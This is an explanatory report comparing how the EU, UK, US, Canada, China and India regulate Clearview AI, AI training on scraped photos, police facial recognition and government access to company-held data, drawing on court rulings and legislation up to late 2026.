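An investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and Italy's IrpiMedia found that Clearview had paid none of its EU fines by April 2025. The company has no offices in the EU for regulators to search and no assets there for them to seize, and American courts generally do not enforce penalties imposed by foreign governments. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable" (Biometric Update, *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*).

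Regulators and campaigners have therefore turned to the people who run Clearview. The Dutch regulator said it was looking into holding the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. A conviction could make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe.

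The orders affected customers more than Clearview itself. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that using Clearview would be illegal, and it can penalise them more easily than it can penalise Clearview. European law has made the product hard to sell in the EU but has not removed Europeans' faces from the database.

Courts are still deciding whether Clearview has to obey foreign privacy laws. In Britain, a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal largely reversed that in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not ruled by early December. The main issues include whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK or only its customers do, and whether its work for foreign governments takes it outside British data protection law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces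 Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The campaign group Privacy International told the court that a private company cannot claim the immunity of the states it serves.

Canadian courts have rejected a similar argument. Clearview stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020 and argued that Alberta's privacy law no longer applied to it. Alberta's Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 December 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*). Clearview had sold its service in the province and had built its business so that it could not avoid collecting Albertans' pictures. Courts in Quebec and British Columbia had ruled against the company earlier in the year. Alberta's regulator still has to get Clearview, a US company, to delete the data.

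### The proposal to ease AI training

The EU may soon make part of the start-up's legal position more secure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a GDPR clause that would let companies rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI. Member states' governments rejected the clause in an April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe (2026), although the EDPB had supported it provided it came with safeguards. The governments had restored it by the time they agreed their common position on 21 October.

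Under their version, companies would not need consent but would still have to weigh their own interests against people's (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). People could object to any use of their data for AI, whatever the lawful basis. A training set could contain sensitive data only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

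None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027. Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree, and their first draft drew more than 1,500 amendments, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Aura Salla, a conservative, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, doubts that Europe can become more competitive by weakening fundamental rights.

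Supporters also want legal certainty. Many developers already rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis without knowing whether a regulator or court will accept it, and that uncertainty is harder on small European companies than on companies with large legal teams.

The sharpest criticism comes from noyb, whose founder Max Schrems calls the clause a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that AI companies' profits would usually take priority over privacy, and that the promised safeguards only repeat existing duties. It expects American companies that have collected data for decades to benefit most. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected instead that the GDPR should stay neutral between technologies. A year after the Commission's proposal, a broad coalition was still campaigning against the package, according to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel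 aux législateurs* (2026).

The two sides disagree partly about what the clause means. Cornelißen reads the text as keeping the balancing test in full, in which case the clause mostly confirms what the EDPB accepted in 2024. If courts instead treat the clause as a presumption in companies' favour, noyb's fears are justified. The change for sensitive data is clearer, because a few stray hospital photographs would no longer put a whole dataset at risk. The right to object would help Meta's users much more than people whose pictures the start-up has scraped, because Meta can notify its users.

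### The same photographs in the United States, China and India

Outside the EU, the start-up's legal position depends on whether it builds the image generator or the face recognition tool, and on who can take action against it.

| Law | Who can act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | National regulators, and individuals who can sue for damages | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
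| Illinois: Biometric Information Privacy Act | Anyone whose biometric data a company collected unlawfully | $1,000 per negligent violation, $5,000 if reckless or intentional |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law | Regulators, prosecutors and individuals | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Act | The Data Protection Board, with no compensation for individuals | 2.5 billion rupees |

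**The United States.** No general federal privacy law requires the start-up to have a legal basis for training an image generator. Congress has protected only certain kinds of data, such as medical records and information about young children. About 20 states have general consumer privacy laws, but these mostly exclude information that people have made public. Still, in 2021 the Federal Trade Commission used its power over deceptive practices to make the photo app company Everalbum delete both pictures and the face recognition models it had trained on them.

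The face recognition tool would be much riskier because of an Illinois law that has required companies since 2008 to get written permission before they collect biometric identifiers such as scans of face geometry. The law excludes photographs, but courts have allowed claims over templates that companies extract from them. People can sue without proving any injury. If the start-up negligently made templates of one million Illinois residents, it could owe $1 billion. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case about its photo-tagging feature.

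The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the same law, and in a 2022 settlement the company agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide. A separate class action covered a nationwide class as well as people in Illinois, Virginia, California and New York. In March 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement that offered them a 23% stake in Clearview instead of cash.

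The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia objected that the deal did too little because Clearview could keep collecting faces. The advocacy group Public Citizen, which represented objectors, said the deal in effect made the victims endorse the conduct they were suing over. On 13 July 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled the approval because people in the nationwide class would get the least and nobody had represented them separately in the negotiations. Judge Hamilton (2026) wrote that neither the equity stake nor the lack of an order for Clearview to stop was inherently unacceptable. The case is back in the lower court, and Clearview, an American company within easy reach of American courts, has still not compensated the class.

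China's Personal Information Protection Law has no equivalent of the GDPR's "legitimate interests" basis, and companies usually rely on consent. But a company may make reasonable use of information that people have already made public, unless they refuse or the use would significantly affect them. Training an image generator on public photos might qualify for this exception. Face templates are sensitive data, so using them requires a specific purpose, strict necessity and separate consent. The face recognition rules that took effect in June 2025 exempt research and algorithm training, but the Personal Information Protection Law still applies to both.

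China's law also requires a company that has to delete data, but finds it technically hard to do so, to stop using the data except to store it and keep it secure. Applied literally to a model that contains someone's face, this rule would require the company to shut down the model, which is stricter than the EU governments' proposal.

**India.** The Digital Personal Data Protection Act became law in 2023, but its main duties start only in May 2027, under rules published in November 2025. It does not cover data that people have made public themselves, so the start-up could use a selfie that a woman had posted publicly without her consent. It could not, in general, use a picture of her that a friend had posted, and a scraper usually cannot tell the two apart. The act has no special category for sensitive data, so it does not treat face templates more strictly than other personal data.

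India's central government can also exempt any state body from the act on grounds such as security or public order. An exempted police force would have no duties under the act when using the start-up's face recognition tool. The GDPR does not apply to police work either, but a separate EU directive does, and it allows police to use biometric data only when strictly necessary.

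## Police use of facial recognition in public places

The EU's AI Act bans police from most live facial scanning of crowds, while the UK, the United States and China have no comparable national ban. Suppose that detectives in Milan, Cardiff, New Orleans and Shenzhen are each looking for a man wanted for armed robbery. They expect him to pass through the city's main railway station and want to compare every passenger's face with a watchlist. They could all use the same software, but the permission they need would differ, and some would need almost none.

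### When the EU ban applies

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban in Article 5(1)(h) applies only if a system carries out remote biometric identification in real time, in a place open to the public, for law enforcement. Places open to the public include those that are privately owned or charge for entry, and law enforcement includes protecting public security. If any of these conditions is not met, the system is usually classed as high-risk instead.

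The Milan scan meets all four conditions. A supermarket that scans for known shoplifters for its own purposes does not meet the last one, though the GDPR would still make the practice hard to justify. A security company that scans on behalf of the police meets it. Borders and migrant detention centres do not count as publicly accessible. The digital rights network EDRi strongly opposes this exclusion in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024). The ban covers only the use of live systems, so European companies can still make and sell them.

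Police may scan live if it is strictly necessary for one of the three purposes listed in RGPD's *Article 5*, an online copy of the text:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying someone suspected of a listed crime for which national law allows a prison sentence of at least four years

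The list of crimes in the European Commission's *Annex II* includes terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, environmental crime and armed robbery, but not pickpocketing. The Milan detectives could therefore look for their robber.

### What the Milan police must do first

The exceptions have no effect until a country passes its own law to use them. A country that does nothing keeps a complete ban, and any country may choose stricter rules. In Milan, the process has four parts:

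1. Italy must pass a law that sets out which exceptions and crimes it accepts and who authorises each use. It must send these rules to the Commission within 30 days.
2. The police must assess how the system would affect fundamental rights, and register it in an EU database. The public cannot see the police entries.
3. A judge, or an independent authority whose decisions are binding, must authorise each use and limit its duration, area and targets.
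4. The police must notify the AI Act regulator and the data protection authority of each use.

In an emergency, the police can start scanning without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results.

The authorisation covers much less than a typical British watchlist. Under Article 5(2), police may use live scanning "only to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". The Milan detectives could probably add the robber's accomplices, but they would struggle to justify adding thousands of people wanted for unrelated crimes. Scanning for terrorist threats is harder to limit in this way, because police may not know whom they are looking for. The legal scholars Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas warn in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that police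 could use the vague idea of a "targeted" person to scan for people who are not suspects in any investigation.

Giannini and Tas also expect the exceptions to differ between countries, because the listed crimes have no common European definition. When they wrote, only some member states defined rape as sex without consent. The same allegation could therefore justify live scanning in one country but not in another.

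The European Commission's *Article 14* prohibits police from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National law can waive this requirement for the police if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and the EU has postponed it, along with other requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027. Until then, Article 5 forbids only decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone and are based solely on the software's output, so one officer's confirmation may be enough.

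A year after the ban took effect, Future of Privacy Forum found that authorities had announced no action under any of the Article 5 bans, and that responsibility for enforcing them was split among many national bodies. EDRi points out that anyone can complain to the AI Act regulator about illegal scanning, but this only helps if the regulator is ready to handle complaints.

### Which countries have used the exceptions

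In late July 2026, a European Commission spokesperson who was asked about Italy's draft decree called the EU AI Act's rule a "clear ban", according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). Government sources replied that Italy would continue to respect EU law, and a parliamentary committee postponed its vote.

In Italy, on 4 August, after the opposition parties had walked out, the committee approved an opinion that the "competent magistrate" should authorise live scanning (Cinelli, *IA, riconoscimento facciale, la Camera*, 2026). The cabinet approved the decree the same day, with changes made after the EU's warning (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia*, 2026). Less than two months later, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026) reported that live scanning had begun.

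Germany's states make most of the country's police law. Hesse changed its law in December 2024, before Italy acted, and police in Frankfurt began live searches around the main railway station in July 2025. EDRi wrote in 2024 that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live scanning. Both cases support EDRi's prediction that the EU's AI Act, which its supporters presented as a ban, would also give governments a template for legalising it.

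### Why searching recordings is legal

The EU's AI Act regulates police use of facial recognition on recorded footage but does not ban it. In the preamble, lawmakers say they treat live scanning more strictly because it has an immediate effect, leaves little chance to check or correct a result, and can make much of the population feel constantly watched. They probably also wanted to avoid ending an established police method. Police in 16 member states, including France, Germany and Italy, already searched recordings or still pictures, according to 2021 figures in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025).

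The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the rules for using facial recognition on recordings. Police need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review, but they can request it up to 48 hours after they start, even if the case isn't urgent. They need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the crime. So the Milan detectives could take a picture from the robbed shop's camera and search the police database for a name without authorisation. They would need authorisation to then trace the named man through a month of station footage. Police may never search without a link to a crime, a threat of a crime or a missing person.

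Giannini and Tas argue that searching recordings may threaten rights more than live scanning does, because police have more footage and more time. Someone might stay away from a demonstration for fear that police will identify the marchers months later. Tracol adds that police could search footage of a protest from years ago after one of the participants has become a political opponent. These objections are strong because a delay gives officers time to catch a wrong match but does not protect a protester whom the software has identified correctly.

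The databases behind such searches are large. Hungary holds about 30 million face pictures, three times its population, and Italy 17 million, according to Tracol. In 2021 the Dutch police deleted 218,000 pictures that they should not have kept, and still had more than 2.65 million.

When the European Parliament and Council of the EU amended the Act in 2026, they kept the ban on live scanning but postponed the duties for searching recordings, along with other high-risk rules, to December 2027. For systems that police already use by that date, the duties apply from August 2030. Until the duties apply, police searches of recordings depend on the police data directive and national law. In 2024, EDRi argued that member states could not search recordings at all until they had updated their national laws to match the Act. That argument is much harder to make while the rules do not apply.

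### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed the police to ban gatherings that break the country's 2021 restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors. The main target was Budapest Pride. Parliament also let the police use face recognition for all petty offences, including attending a banned march, which carried a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Officers send pictures to a state forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs.

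Two of the AI Act's four conditions are easy to apply here, because a street is a public place and comparing marchers with official photographs is remote identification. The government could make a weak argument that fining marchers is not law enforcement under the Act because a petty offence is not a crime. However, EU law has its own concept of a criminal offence, and the Act also counts protecting public security as law enforcement.

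The case therefore depends mostly on timing. If the institute sent back names while people were still marching, the scanning would be live. No exception would apply, because attending a banned march is not on the list of crimes and is punished with a fine instead of prison. If the police sent the pictures the next morning, the ban on live scanning would not apply. The duties for scanning recordings had not yet taken effect, and even when they do, the exemption for a first identification might let the police name every marcher without a judge's approval.

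The Budapest march went ahead on 28 June 2025 with a very large crowd, and the police later said they would not take action against participants. No court had to decide whether the facial recognition system was live. The example shows that a ban on live facial recognition does little to protect demonstrators if the police are willing to wait a day to identify them. Human rights law offers the best protection in such a case, because of a judgment against Russia.

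### Glukhin v. Russia

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of this on the messaging service Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the underground a week after his journey. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then less than €300, for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration using a quickly assembled object.

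Glukhin complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against members of the Council of Europe, a larger organisation than the EU. Russia never confirmed that it had used face recognition. The judges inferred it, partly because the police could not otherwise explain how they had identified him so fast. On 4 July 2023 they ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his right to private life, both when it identified him from the pictures and when it used live cameras to find him. They also found that Russia had violated his freedom of expression. They considered such an intrusive method unjustified because his protest had been peaceful and his offence minor.

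This reasoning covers much of what the AI Act leaves out in the Hungarian case, because it applies to pictures as well as live cameras and concerns people punished for peaceful protest. Hungary and the UK must obey the court's rulings against them, but enforcement is slow because a protester must normally lose in the national courts first. Russia had left the Council of Europe by the time of the judgment and refuses to carry it out. According to Tracol, Moscow police still use face recognition in the underground.

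### The United Kingdom: Bridges and what followed

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds in Cardiff when he was there, first in a shopping street before Christmas 2017 and then at a protest outside an arms fair. On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds.

The main problem was the force's policy, which left officers to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also written an inadequate data protection assessment and had not properly checked the software for racial or sex bias. But the judges accepted that the scanning itself was proportionate, because its benefits outweighed the small effect on Bridges.

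Tracol treats the continued scanning in both South Wales and Moscow as evidence that courts are too weak to enforce the law on face recognition. This is convincing for Moscow but not for South Wales. The Court of Appeal required clearer rules about who could be put on a watchlist and where the cameras could be used, but it did not forbid live scanning, and the police responded by writing those rules.

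Those rules still come mostly from the police. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, published national guidance in 2022, and each force has its own policy. Parliament has passed no law on face recognition, so forces rely on their general common-law powers, within the limits of data protection, equality and human rights law.

In Cardiff, a senior police officer could authorise a facial recognition scan at a station without a judge. There is no fixed list of crimes that can justify a scan, and the watchlist could include thousands of people, such as suspects, people wanted by the courts and missing people. The police would normally announce the operation, put up signs and immediately delete the face template of anyone who did not match.

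The government plans to replace this arrangement with a law that gives the police and other public bodies specific powers and duties. It set out the plan on 4 November 2026 in its reply to a public consultation, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). A new independent body would take over the existing oversight roles and have powers to enforce standards. The Home Office says that the public supports a specific law, but admits that people disagree about what it should contain. It drew on the consultation and on research with 3,920 adults in England and Wales.

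In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan for a statutory code of practice and a similar code for companies, though he had some concerns. He had seen police forces working differently from one another, which national standards could correct.

But the response did not say how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable, or whether the new body would have enough money. It also did not say which safeguards would go into the act rather than the code, which ministers can usually change more easily. The details should appear in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced when Webster wrote on 17 November.

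Campaigners such as Big Brother Watch want live scanning stopped, so a law authorising it would not satisfy them. The announced plan does not clearly require the Cardiff detectives to get a judge's approval or to limit live scanning to serious crimes, the two safeguards that most distinguish the EU's rules from current British practice.

### The United States: local bans and state limits

The United States has no federal statute on when police may scan faces. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether scanning a face in public is a search. In 2018 the court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records. A lawyer could argue that tracking someone by face across a city is similar, but the argument is weaker for a single scan at a station door.

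US states and cities have set different rules for police use of face recognition. In 2019, San Francisco became the first large city to ban its police from using it, and Boston followed in 2020. Washington State requires a warrant for real-time identification or persistent tracking, except in emergencies or when a court approves a search for a missing person. Police there must also tell defendants before trial that they used the software. Tracol notes that Virginia lets local police use face recognition to search for a person without a warrant if they have reasonable suspicion that the person committed a crime.

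Many places set no specific limits on police use of facial recognition, even if they restrict companies. New York City's biometric privacy law, which took effect in July 2021, excludes government agencies. Tracol cites Amnesty International's finding that the city's police used facial recognition about 22,000 times from 2017 to 2021.

Local bans are also easy to get around. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had asked police in neighbouring areas to run searches for them. The New Orleans case is even closer to the Milan scan. The city's rules allowed police to use a picture to search for a suspect in a violent crime. In 2025 the Post reported that for about two years officers had received live alerts from a private camera network that scanned passers-by against a watchlist. The police chief had suspended the alerts shortly before the report. A European force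 could not avoid the AI Act's ban in this way, because the ban also covers anyone who scans on the police's behalf.

### Mobile Fortify

In the federal government's most controversial use of face recognition, agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection scan people's faces on American streets with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The app searches government databases and returns personal details, including whether the person has been ordered removed from the country. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that the app had made mistakes and that agents had used it on American citizens.

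With the app, an agent chooses one person to scan, whereas the station scan covers everybody. But the app compares that person with a huge database instead of a short watchlist, so anyone with a photograph in government files can come up as a match, whether or not the government is looking for them.

Agents used the Mobile Fortify app during a large immigration operation in Minnesota in early 2026. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, argue that the method necessarily involved scanning citizens, because agents do not know people's status until they scan them. They add that agencies can keep the data and use it for other purposes. Their article is advocacy, drawing on a submission to the United Nations by a group that campaigns for Black immigrants, but their point about citizens follows from how the app works.

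ICE wants to extend the method through a second app, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. ICE could give the app to more than a thousand local police agencies that help with immigration enforcement. It would check people's status against hundreds of millions of images. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union called the document "embarrassingly cursory" and objected that the system would keep people's data for 15 years. He also warned that local officers have no training in immigration decisions. Supporters can argue that a quick check may clear someone an agent would otherwise detain, although this depends on how reliable the match is.

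Opponents have so far challenged the app mainly in court. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security over its immigration operations, including its use of Mobile Fortify. States may have more control over the second app than over the first. They cannot regulate how federal agents do their work, but the Constitution prevents the federal government from forcing local police to help. A state could therefore forbid its own officers to use the second app, and a state with a warrant rule could extend that rule to immigration checks.

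### China: the public security clause

China has detailed national rules on face recognition, which apply mostly to organisations that scan their customers, residents or staff. The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued them in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 June. Companies may not make face recognition the only way to prove one's identity if another method would work as well. They must assess the risks before using it, and an organisation that stores the face data of at least 100,000 people must register with the provincial internet regulator.

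The same measures allow face recognition devices in public places if they are necessary for maintaining public security. Whoever installs them must choose the area reasonably and put up a prominent sign, and may not put them in places such as hotel rooms, public toilets or changing rooms. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule, and also allows the operator to use the pictures only for public security unless people separately consent to another use.

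The only test is "public security", which the measures do not define. They do not list eligible crimes, set a minimum sentence or time limit, or require a judge's approval. The Shenzhen police could scan the station for the robber, a lost child or people on their way to petition the government, and could keep scanning after they had found the robber. State bodies also do not have to tell people how their data is used if doing so would obstruct official work.

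The clause does restrict users other than the police. A shopping centre that installs face recognition to study its customers cannot easily describe that as public security. People have won cases over face recognition against companies. In 2021 a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete the face data of Guo Bing, a law professor who had objected to its entry system. A passenger who objected to the Shenzhen scan would have to show that it was unnecessary for public security, which the police themselves largely decide.

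### Who authorises, for what, and what people can do about it

The table covers the rules in early December 2026, except where it gives another date.

| System | Who authorises | For which offences | Notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, live scanning where national law allows it | A judge or independent authority, for each use | Listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years, plus victims, missing people and serious threats | Police notify two regulators, and the public register omits police systems | Complaint to a regulator, or a court case |
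| EU, recordings, from 2 December 2027 | A judge or reviewable authority, up to 48 hours after the start, but nobody for a first identification | Any crime, with a link to a specific case | Annual reports to regulators | Complaint to a regulator, or a court case |
| United Kingdom | A senior police officer | No fixed list | Usually signs and advance publication | Complaint to the data protection regulator, or a court case |
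| Washington State, live scanning | A judge, except in emergencies | Crimes for which police can get a warrant, plus missing people | Police tell defendants before trial | A challenge to the evidence in court |
| United States, Mobile Fortify | The agency itself | Immigration enforcement, with no list of crimes | No general duty to tell the person | A federal lawsuit |
| China | The police themselves | Anything necessary for public security | A sign, with exceptions for state bodies | Complaint to the authorities, or a court case with little prospect against the police |
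| Russia, in the Glukhin case (2019) | The police themselves | Even a minor protest offence | None | A judgment in Strasbourg that Russia ignores |

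## Government access to data that companies hold

Police can often find out where someone has been from records that companies already hold. A phone network records which masts a phone connects to, an app may sell its users' locations, and a bank records where its customers spend money. Separate laws govern what companies may do with these records and when officials can demand, buy or search them. The GDPR lets a company hand over personal data when another law requires it to, and American state privacy laws generally make exceptions for police requests.

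AI has made that body of law more important because the cost of labour used to limit surveillance about as much as the law did. In a hypothetical case where an agency holds a year of phone, payment and travel records on one million people, an analyst who spent ten minutes on each person would need about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. If software could read each file for two cents, the same job would cost $20,000. Software can also match records that different companies hold under different names and pick out people whose behaviour fits a pattern.

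### The third-party doctrine and Carpenter

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment usually requires police to get a warrant before searching a home, which means persuading a judge that they have probable cause to expect evidence of a crime there. Bank records have much less protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they share with a bank, and in 1979 it ruled the same way on the phone numbers people dial. Under this *third-party doctrine*, people who give information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it on. Police can normally get such records with a subpoena, which does not require a judge to find probable cause.

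The US Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of phone location records. Investigators of a series of shop robberies had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's records without one, with about 100 location points a day. Five of the nine justices held that this was a search. They reasoned that people do not meaningfully choose to share their location, since a phone sends it automatically, and that the records add up to a detailed history of someone's life.

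The majority called its decision narrow. The decision leaves in place the older rulings on bank records and dialled numbers, and does not address ordinary security cameras or collection for national security. The nurse's location history is fairly well protected if the police demand it from her phone company.

### Buying records instead of demanding them

The police may be able to buy much the same location history. If the weather app on the nurse's phone shares her location with advertising companies, a data broker can collect it and sell it to an agency. A 1986 law bars phone and email companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not cover most brokers.

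The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought location data that included phones in the United States, and that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for purchased data. Its staff had searched the American part of the data five times in two and a half years. That is not mass surveillance, but the agency's legal position would have allowed far more searches. Advisers to the Director of National Intelligence concluded in a report released in 2023 that commercial data now covers nearly everyone, in detail that agencies could once get only by targeting a person, if at all.

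Critics of government purchases of personal data have the better argument when the data is location history, because it exposes the same private details that the Supreme Court protected in *Carpenter*. Their argument is weaker for data such as property records, which have always been public. Defenders of the purchases argue that it would be odd to forbid the FBI to buy what a shoe company or a foreign spy can buy, but the Fourth Amendment restricts the government because the government has powers that companies lack, such as arrest.

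In April 2024 the US House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to require a court order for many government purchases of personal data from brokers, but the Senate never voted on the bill. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases.

### Licence plates and traffic stops

In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was using a national network of licence plate readers to find drivers whose journeys looked suspicious. An algorithm flagged cars based on their origin, destination and route. Agents could then pass a tip to local police, who stopped the car for a minor offence such as speeding or failing to signal. After Alek Schott, a Houston man, made an overnight work trip to southern Texas in 2022, officers searched his truck for more than an hour. They found nothing illegal, and he sued.

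A driver stopped in this way may never learn that software chose the car. Courts accept a traffic violation as a valid reason for a stop even if the officer had another motive, so the software's role may not come up unless the driver sues. Supporters can reply that smugglers follow recognisable routes and that experienced officers have always looked for them. But the software can compare every car's journeys over weeks, while an officer sees only the cars on one road.

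Government agencies can also get financial records in bulk. Documents that the American Civil Liberties Union published in 2023 showed that hundreds of police agencies could search more than 145 million records of money transfers collected by a centre in Arizona. Most of the senders were not suspected of anything.

Local police often get license plate data from Flock Safety, an American company that supplies cameras to police forces, businesses and residents' associations. A police force can let other forces across the country search its cameras. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers had run thousands of searches related to immigration enforcement. It also found that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety. Flock later restricted some searches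 across state lines and paused its pilot projects with federal agencies.

Whether police need a warrant to use a network of license plate cameras depends on how much the network reveals about drivers' movements. In January 2026 a federal judge in Virginia ruled that the city of Norfolk did not need warrants for its Flock cameras, because they did not yet capture enough to reconstruct all of a driver's movements. On that reasoning, using the cameras without a warrant could become unconstitutional as a city adds more of them, or as software gets better at inferring where cars went between them.

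### Section 702 and searches for Americans' messages

Intelligence agencies have a separate power to demand messages under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. The agencies routinely collect Americans' emails, messages and calls in the process, as McKinney (2026) points out in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. If the Houston nurse writes to a cousin in Mexico whom an agency is targeting, the agency gets both sides of the conversation.

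The dispute is mainly about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the stored messages for the nurse's name. The government argues that it has already collected the messages lawfully, and that a warrant requirement would slow investigations and warnings to victims of hacking. Opponents call such searches "backdoor searches" because agents can read an American's messages without the warrant they would need to collect them directly. The FBI reported up to 3.4 million searches using Americans' details in 2021, although a large share concerned a single hacking investigation. After rule changes and a new way of counting, the figure for 2024 was about 5,500.

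In April 2024, an amendment requiring a warrant to search for Americans' communications in data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act failed in the House on a tied vote of 212 to 212. A federal judge in New York later ruled, in a decision made public in January 2025, that the FBI had needed a warrant for such searches in a terrorism case.

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lapsed on 12 June 2026. Attempts to extend it temporarily had failed with opposition from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames President Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill that could not pass.

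Collection continued, and companies still had to hand over messages. A federal court approves the programme for a year at a time, and the law lets collection continue until that approval runs out (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge the orders and stop cooperating in the meantime, though people on all sides thought such challenges would probably fail. The current approval reportedly runs to March 2027, so in mid-June 2026 Congress had about nine months to agree on a new law before collection had to end.

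Officials credit Section 702 with contributing to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to McDaniel. That figure reflects how much analysts use the programme, but not how often they could have learned the same thing another way. It also doesn't measure how useful the searches for Americans are, and those are the searches a warrant rule would affect.

### The European Union: data retention and the national security exemption

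If the nurse lived in Lyon, the most important limit on the state would come from the EU's Court of Justice. European governments have often wanted phone companies to keep everyone's records in case the police need them later. In 2014 the court struck down an EU directive that required companies to keep them for between six months and two years. It has since ruled that a country may not order companies to keep the whole population's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. (Traffic data shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said.)

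In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice allowed a national security exception to its ban on general data retention. A government facing a serious threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable may order phone and internet companies to keep all users' traffic and location data for a limited period, and a court or independent body must be able to review the order. France has issued a one-year order and renewed it each year, so phone companies there continuously keep their customers' location records.

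The EU's Court of Justice loosened its limits on data retention somewhat in 2024, when it allowed general retention of internet addresses, under strict conditions, even for investigating copyright offences. EU rules due to apply from August 2026 would also make it easier to get records across borders, by letting a prosecutor in one member state order a service provider in another to produce data, normally within ten days.

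In these cases, the governments argued that the court had no jurisdiction because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The judges held that EU law does apply when a law puts duties on companies, but not to what an intelligence service does by itself. The AI Act's national security exemption is broader, because it also covers private contractors working for an intelligence service.

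If French intelligence officers ran a model over the retained records to find people who behave like terrorists, EU law would govern how the phone company kept the records and handed them over. But the AI Act would not require anyone to test the model, document it or have a person check its results. EU law would offer a little more protection if the government ordered the phone company to run the analysis itself, because the 2020 ruling requires reliable and non-discriminatory criteria and a person to re-examine every match.

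Digital rights groups, including EDRi, object that the exemption leaves the most intrusive uses of AI to national law, where protection varies most. The spyware cases in Greece, Hungary and Spain illustrate their concern. Supporters reply that the treaties make national security each member state's sole responsibility, and that intelligence services cannot operate if they have to disclose their tools. They can add that intelligence services remain subject to national oversight bodies and the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021 that court accepted bulk interception by the UK in principle but required independent authorisation from the outset.

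The treaty argument is strong for intelligence services but weaker for their contractors, because the Court of Justice has been willing to regulate companies that act on a government's orders. EU lawmakers could probably have kept some duties for private suppliers, such as testing a model before selling it to a spy agency, without telling the agency how to use it.

### China: duties to assist and the limits on paper

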